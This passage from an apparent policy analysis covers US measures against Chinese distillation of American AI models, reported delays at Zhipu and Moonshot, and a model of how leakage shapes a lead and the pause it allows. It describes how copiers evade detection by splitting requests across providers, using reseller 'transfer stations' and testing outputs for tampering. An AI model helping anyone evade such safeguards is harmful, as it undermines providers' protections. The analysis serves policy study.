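| 22 April | A House committee passes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would identify and blacklist copiers and allow sanctions | None unless it becomes law |
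| 23 April | White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Promises companies intelligence about copiers and advice on defences | No penalties |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Names six Chinese companies and recommends defences | Advice only |
| 19 November | Commerce Department rule on rented computing | Requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Binding |

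The one binding government measure concerns chips, so the companies have mostly had to protect their outputs themselves. CNAS sorts the signs they can look for into four kinds: what a customer asks for, who the customer is, where the requests come from, and how the account is used over time.

A provider can learn little from a single account. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could make. The provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together, and copiers make this harder by spreading their requests across several companies. If some requests for an OpenAI model go to OpenAI and others go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, each company sees only part of the campaign. Grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" also hide the customer's identity.

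*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its defences in October. The company stopped users from editing conversation history, a change that makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, and separated its models from one another more strictly.

The government has mostly contributed information. In NSTM-4, the White House promised to "explore" ways to hold copiers accountable, but IAPS complains that it offered no specific penalties or enforcement plan. H.R. 8283 would provide both. The Commerce Department would identify companies that copy models and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, and the president could impose financial sanctions.

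The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, but there is no public sign of a vote by the full House since. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A second bipartisan bill would have NIST, the government's standards agency, help companies defend themselves (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

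Zhou reported that, as of mid-October, Washington hadn't put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Doing so might not achieve much. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and Anthropic still caught it using Claude in June 2026.

### The rule on rented chips

The November rule covers the other resource that Chinese developers get from abroad, computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to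 all Chinese customers combined, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of smuggling.

The limit equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Each H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 percent of that in training, so 750 of them would complete about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. Training a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time on a trillion copied tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations, which would take these chips 23 days. A new model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years.

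The rule therefore puts far more pressure on a company that pretrains large models abroad than on one that only wants to train an existing model on copied answers. A company might also rent small amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, though it would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS may still change the limit.

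### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report published on 26 November, a week after the new chip rule took effect. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but two people said it had fallen behind schedule. One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but that person thought the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

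Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would put the release of Kimi K4 around mid-2027. A person familiar with the company also said that safeguards had slowed its work (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot has responded by copying Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

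All of this comes from anonymous sources, and only one person linked Zhipu's delay to the safeguards. Someone whose project is late may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the 750-billion-weight model behind Zhipu's latest release, and an increase of that size could cause delays on its own.

The timing helps somewhat to separate the effects of the two measures. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, and existing data centres still had almost three months to comply. The rule therefore can't explain much of the delay up to that point, but NVIDIA's limits on its cloud partners and the general chip shortage might. The effects will be much harder to separate in 2027, because both measures will be in force all year.

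Tencent's delay suggests that a lack of chips can hold up a Chinese model even without safeguards, which makes the safeguards look less important. The company said in November that its next model would be late, and a Counterpoint Research analyst attributed the slowdown at Chinese developers to chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent isn't one of the six companies in the September advisory, though it may have copied American models without being caught.

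A late release doesn't necessarily mean a larger lead either. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets the model perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If that's true, Zhipu lost little ground even though GLM-5.5 was late.

### Why copying is hard to stop

A company that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's outputs, so the only complete protection is not to sell it. Safeguards can make copying slower and less useful, but making it more expensive probably won't deter anyone. At $10 per million tokens, for example, a trillion tokens would cost $10 million. Even if safeguards doubled that to $20 million, it would be a small sum for a company spending hundreds of millions on training.

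Moonshot's move to Google and Meta shows a weakness in relying on each company's own defences. A copier that loses access to the best American model can turn to the second best, so Anthropic's safeguards might delay copiers by no longer than the second-best model lags behind the best. The weakest safeguards among the leading developers may therefore matter more than the strongest. Google has some defences, and recognised a large copying campaign in progress in February, but a longer delay would require all the leading companies to be hard to copy at the same time.

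Open-weight models create a similar problem on the Chinese side. Suppose safeguards give each of the six companies named in September only a 20 percent chance of copying a particular skill. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 percent. The others could then learn the skill from that company's published weights. But they would have to wait for the release, so safeguards can delay the spread of a skill even when they fail to stop the first copy.

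Chinese developers can also buy training data. A 20 November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Better account checks at Anthropic or OpenAI would not prevent those sales, and companies that lose access to the outputs of American models will have more reason to buy.

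CNAS and IAPS want companies and government agencies to share what they know about copiers. Sharing is the most promising of the remaining defences, because a campaign spread over four providers may be obvious only to someone who can see the activity at all four. But the companies are competitors and have promised their customers privacy. IAPS criticises H.R. 8283 for leaving open whether antitrust and privacy law allow them to cooperate. Resolving that question might slow copying more than another list of offenders would.

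### The burden on honest users

Detection also flags people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers. A system that detects 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 22,500 copiers and almost 100,000 honest customers. A stricter system would catch more copiers but also flag more honest customers.

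The effect on those customers depends on how the provider responds. Customers can complain if the provider blocks their accounts. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied material is less useful. An honest customer mistaken for a copier would then get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous in medicine or engineering. Copiers may cope better, because the agencies report that copiers already test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

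Researchers have particular reason to worry about measures against copying, because someone studying whether a model is safe may send it thousands of similar questions from a new account, much as a copier would. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, supports action against industrial copying but fears that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. Such a law might also stop American developers from using distillation while foreign ones carried on. Maldonado calls legislation "only a stopgap" and wants more investment in technical defences.

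Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news service, reported more specific objections to H.R. 8283. The bill's definition of copying relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which each company writes and can change at any time. Critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, protect open-source development and safety research, and require a public summary of the evidence against every company on the proposed list of offenders.

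These changes would weaken the law only slightly. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has disclosed involved huge networks of fraudulent accounts, so a narrower law would still cover them. The September advisory shows why a public summary of the evidence would be useful. It includes gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download. It also reports that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version. Still, a company facing sanctions should be able to challenge mistakes like these.

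IAPS would broaden the bill in one respect, by treating this kind of copying as theft of trade secrets, which would allow further sanctions. Maldonado points out that a model's outputs aren't trade secrets under existing law, and it would be odd to call something secret when the company sells it to millions of people. Ownership is also an awkward question for American developers, because people still dispute who owns the data in those developers' models, as Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

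### What success would look like in 2027

If the safeguards work, how much they slow Chinese developers should depend on how important distillation has been. The three security agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and the House report found that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. If they are right, Chinese models should fall behind by many months. If Toner is right that other factors have mattered at least as much, Chinese developers should lose less time and make up some of it in other ways.

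If safeguards lengthened the lead by only a month, they might be worth having, but a single comparison couldn't show that they had worked. At the frontier's recent pace, a month of lead equals about 1.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the error range for Kimi K3's score alone is 5 points wide. A gain of six months, or about 7 points, would be much easier to detect, especially if it lasted through several Chinese releases. It would also bring the lead to about 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's target range.

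The size of any gain also depends on which estimate of the current lag is used. Ahmed warns that Chinese models may fall nine months behind, which is two or three months more than the lag on Epoch's index in September. But IAPS cites a British government estimate from the spring that already put the best Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind, a difference of only about one month. Anyone claiming to have slowed leakage should measure the lag on the same index before and after.

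Longer gaps between Chinese releases would also increase the average American lead. Suppose Moonshot were the only Chinese developer near the frontier and each of its models came out five months behind. With six months between releases, its lag would grow from five months to eleven before the next model arrived, an average of eight. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to seventeen months and average eleven, three months more. In practice DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu would release models in between, so the increase would be smaller unless they slowed down as well.

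Kimi K4 should provide a clearer test. If the American frontier keeps rising at 14 points a year, it will be near 178 on Epoch's index by mid-July 2027. A Kimi K4 released then would have to score about 172 to be as close to the frontier as K3 was at its release. A score of about 164 would put it a year behind. Moonshot's result alone won't be enough to judge the national lead, however, because that depends on the best Chinese model, whoever makes it.

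Comparing Moonshot with Zhipu may help separate the effects of safeguards from those of the chip rule. Moonshot depends on computing power rented abroad, and Cornelißen cites a report that overseas NVIDIA chips were crucial to K3. Zhipu has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Zhipu after the February deadline, the chip rule is probably the main cause. If both fall behind by similar amounts, safeguards are a more likely explanation, though Zhipu also expects the rule to hurt it.

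Comparing skills would also help, ideally using private tests. Having fewer chips should slow a developer down on most skills, while less copying should slow it most on those that copiers have targeted, such as programming and using software tools, provided it can't get equally good material from Google, Meta or a contractor.

The number of copying attempts that American companies report will be a poor guide to whether leakage has slowed. A fall from 190 million exchanges to 50 million could mean that the safeguards had worked or that copiers had learned to hide. If Chinese developers began paying for large amounts of expert-written training material, that would be better evidence that the safeguards had worked, because a company that could still get good answers from Claude would have little reason to spend the money.

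## How many months of caution a leaking lead can pay for

A six-month lead can allow a pause of more than six months, because a rival that copies the leader slows down when the leader stops producing anything new to copy. But copying also keeps the lead short. A simple model can combine the two effects, though its numbers are assumptions for illustration, since nobody has measured how much leakage adds to Chinese progress.

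### A model of the gap

Measure capability in months of normal frontier progress, and let *G* be the leader's advantage on that scale. Three rates then determine what happens to it:

- *r* is the leader's speed, which is 1 at the normal pace.
- *g* is the speed the follower would have without copying.
- *k* is leakage, the extra speed the follower gets from copying for each month of gap.

The follower's total speed is *g* + *kG*, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The gap therefore changes at the rate

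d*G*/d*t* = *r* − *g* − *kG*,

and it settles where the two sides move equally fast, at

*G* = (*r* − *g*)/*k*.

With *r* = 1, *g* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.1, that is 6 months. At this distance the follower gets 0.4 of its speed from its own work and 0.6 from copying. Parrack's estimate that American research is 1.9 times as fast would raise *g* to about 0.53.

| Change | The gap settles at |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
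| Leakage halves, to *k* = 0.05 | 12 months |
| The follower's own speed halves, to *g* = 0.2 | 8 months |
| The leader slows to *r* = 0.7 | 3 months |

Halving leakage always doubles the lead in this model. Halving the speed of the follower's own research, which chip controls might do, lengthens the lead more when that research accounts for more of the follower's progress. If *g* were 0.8 and *k* were 0.033, the gap would again be 6 months, but halving *g* would triple it to 18. Chip controls are therefore a better tool than safeguards against copying if the rival mostly does its own research, but a worse one if it mostly copies.

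The lead also grows slowly. If leakage halved today, the lead would grow to only 8.7 months by the end of the first year and 10.2 months by the end of the second. A government that judged its safeguards after twelve months would see less than half of their eventual effect.

### Stopping and slowing down

If the leader stops completely when it is 6 months ahead, the gap after *t* months is 10*e*^(−0.1*t*) − 4, which reaches zero after about 9 months. Without leakage, the follower would need 15 months to catch up at its own speed of 0.4.

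Outsiders can estimate the gap but not how much of the follower's speed comes from copying. Each row of this table describes a follower that stays exactly 6 months behind while the leader works at its normal pace:

| Follower's own speed (*g*) | Leakage (*k*) | Share of speed from copying | Time to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 percent | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 30 percent | 7.1 months |
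| 0.4 | 0.10 | 60 percent | 9.2 months |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 90 percent | 15.4 months |

Officials in Washington who call distillation the main reason for China's progress have the strongest grounds for thinking that America could pause without losing its lead, because a rival that depends on copying would slow down too. If Toner is right that other factors have mattered at least as much, the pause would have to be shorter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which is consistent with that company not needing to copy American models at all.

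Copying can't carry the follower past the leader, because the term *kG* disappears when the gap does. The follower overtakes only if its own speed is greater than the leader's. A leader can therefore slow down indefinitely and stay ahead, as long as it remains faster than *g*. To keep a lead of *L* months, it needs a speed of

*r* = *g* + *kL*.

With the original numbers, a leader willing to accept a two-month lead could work at 60% of its normal speed indefinitely.

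Slowing down can also give a leader more time than stopping. At half speed, a leader takes 24 months to make 12 months' worth of progress, which gives it an extra year for safety work. Its lead falls from 6 months to about 1.5. But if the follower had *g* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.05, it would overtake the leader after 18 months. The measured gap on the first day would be the same in both cases, so a government couldn't tell from the gap alone whether it could safely run at half speed for two years.

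A leader that resumes full speed after a pause regains some of its lead. A six-month stop would cut the original 6-month lead to 1.5 months, but a year after the leader resumed, the lead would be back to 4.6 months. An early, short pause therefore reduces the lead less than it first appears to, provided the leader has time to recover before anything decisive happens. Scott Alexander's plan doesn't leave that time, because it saves the pause until just before superintelligence.

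### Where the model fails

Rivals copy the models a company sells, which may be weaker than the ones it has internally. If the leader's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, a follower that settles six months behind the public models is nine months behind the internal ones. Each month of delay before release adds a month to the internal lead. Such delays happen in practice, as when Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its partners did.

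The follower may also work harder when it sees a chance to catch up. If Beijing responded to an American stop by giving its developers more chips and money, *g* might rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the follower would catch up in 7 months instead of 9. A government might see a public pause as the best opportunity it would ever get, so planners should assume that *g* will rise.

Real progress comes in jumps. Kimi K3 reduced the measured gap by more than two months in a day, which is more than the 1.5-month lead left after two years at half speed. A new training method could change the gap even more, widening or narrowing it depending on who found the method.

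The equation is least plausible when the gap is very wide, because copying in it speeds up without limit as the gap grows, however weak the student's base model is. If copying could add at most 0.6 to the follower's speed, a leader that sped up to 1.9 would gain 0.9 months on the follower every month, and the gap would keep growing.

### What a month of lead is worth

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability with a 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

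According to METR (2026), its original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A six-month lead was therefore a factor of

2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8

at the old rate, and is a factor of

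2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

at the new one. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At today's rate, a rival six months behind would manage about 8.5 hours, whereas at the old rate it would have managed 15.

Epoch AI's index supports the same conclusion. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, so six months of progress amounts to 7 points. Models not trained to reason step by step gain 6 points a year, so for them six months amounts to only 3.

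The new doubling time of 3.6 months is probably about right for the tasks METR uses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the new doubling time is equally robust, time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

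Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises at a nearly regular rate as task length multiplies, so this matters less when comparing models that can both work through tasks of several hours.

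A bigger problem is that most of METR's tasks have clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. So on ordinary research work, a six-month lead may be worth well under a factor of 3.2.

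For some purposes, a month is worth as much as it was before. A hospital that needs two months to install an update still needs two months, as does a diplomat arranging an inspection. Faster progress makes a lead more useful to an attacker or an army that can use new abilities immediately, but it doesn't give defenders or negotiators any more time. It also makes errors in estimating the lead more serious. A government that overestimates its lead by one month now misjudges the ratio of the two sides' horizons by 21 percent, compared with 10 percent at the old rate.

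### Whether a lead can grow by itself

So far the model has held the leader's speed fixed, but AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much it helps. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

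The main measurement, from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, was a 1.9-times speed-up (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) therefore calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

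Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible precaution against another kind of leakage, but readers have to trust METR's judgement as a result. METR also doesn't estimate the pace of progress in China, so its assessment can't show whether the American lead is growing.

The model can show what would happen under different assumptions. Here the gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace, and the lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present ability. Both are the values at which the gap and lag eventually settle.

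| What becomes 1.9 times as fast | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 6 months |
| The leader's research only | 15 months | 7.9 months |
| Both sides' own research | 11.4 months | 6 months |
| Both sides' own research, and copying | 6 months | 3.2 months |

Even if only the leader sped up, rivals' lag in calendar time would grow by less than two months, although the capability gap would more than double. If AI also helped rivals copy faster, the lag would almost halve. A steady American acceleration could therefore leave China further behind in capability while making a pause of any given length riskier.

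For a lead to keep growing, being ahead must itself make the leader faster. Suppose that each month of gap adds an amount *a* to the difference between the two sides' own speeds, because the leader has better AI researchers. The equation becomes

d*G*/d*t* = *r* − *g* + (*a* − *k*)*G*.

The gap still settles if *a* is smaller than *k*, meaning that the leader gains less from its better AI than the follower gains from copying it. With *a* = 0.05 and the original numbers, it settles at 12 months. If *a* is larger than *k*, the gap keeps growing. With *a* = 0.15, a 6-month gap grows to 21 months after one year and 48 months after two.

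Nobody has measured *a*, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a way to think about it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Doubling the pace of overall progress without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

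The benefit of having better AI researchers than a rival is limited for the same reason. Algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a company whose AI makes its researchers twice as productive as its rival's would improve its algorithms only 1.4 times as fast. Rivals can also rent the leader's public models as assistants, which lowers *a*. But if the leader keeps its best research models to itself, it raises *a* and lowers *k*, so a secret lead is the kind most likely to keep growing.

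Public scores don't show this happening. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it was 4.2 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind at its release in July 2026. The one-point difference is well within the margin of error, and both figures leave out private models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

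Forecasters disagree about how far the acceleration will go. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace all the human researchers at a leading company sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Anthropic may have misjudged its own position too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

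A runaway lead is a serious possibility for 2027, but it would require AI to get better at work where METR still finds it weak. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the results useful. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement and is hard to train with reinforcement learning because success is slow to confirm. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help; researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life".

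### What the strategies could afford

The waiting period that Amodei proposes would shorten the lead only modestly. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If twelve months of progress took fourteen as a result, the leader would move at 0.86 of its full speed and its lead would settle at 4.6 months instead of 6. The leader could gain an extra year for alignment only by slowing to half speed, which would leave almost no margin for error.

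A company acting alone can stop for less time, because an American rival that has as many chips and does most of its own research has a *g* close to 1. With a two-month lead over such a rival, the company could stop for little more than two months before the rival caught up.

Anthropic's coalition plan needs a lead of 12 to 24 months. If nothing else changes, that requires cutting leakage by between half and three-quarters. Even a three-quarters cut would take 16 months to extend the lead from 6 months to 12, so if the cut were made now, the lead would reach 12 months in the spring of 2028. Ending leakage completely would take 10 months to achieve the same increase. Cutting leakage by a third would eventually produce the nine-month gap that Ahmed warns of.

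Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards depends on how long the talks take. With the original numbers, six months of unsuccessful talks would leave a 1.5-month lead, and nine months would leave none. American negotiators would therefore need to set a deadline well before the nine-month mark, and Beijing could benefit from drawing the talks out.

Dominance needs a lead of two or three years at ordinary speeds, and the model produces one that long only if leakage almost disappears or the lead grows at a runaway pace. With a runaway lead, theft becomes a greater danger than leakage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a fully automated researcher, and perhaps the AI itself. Stealing the AI would erase even a 48-month lead, however well the company had protected its outputs.
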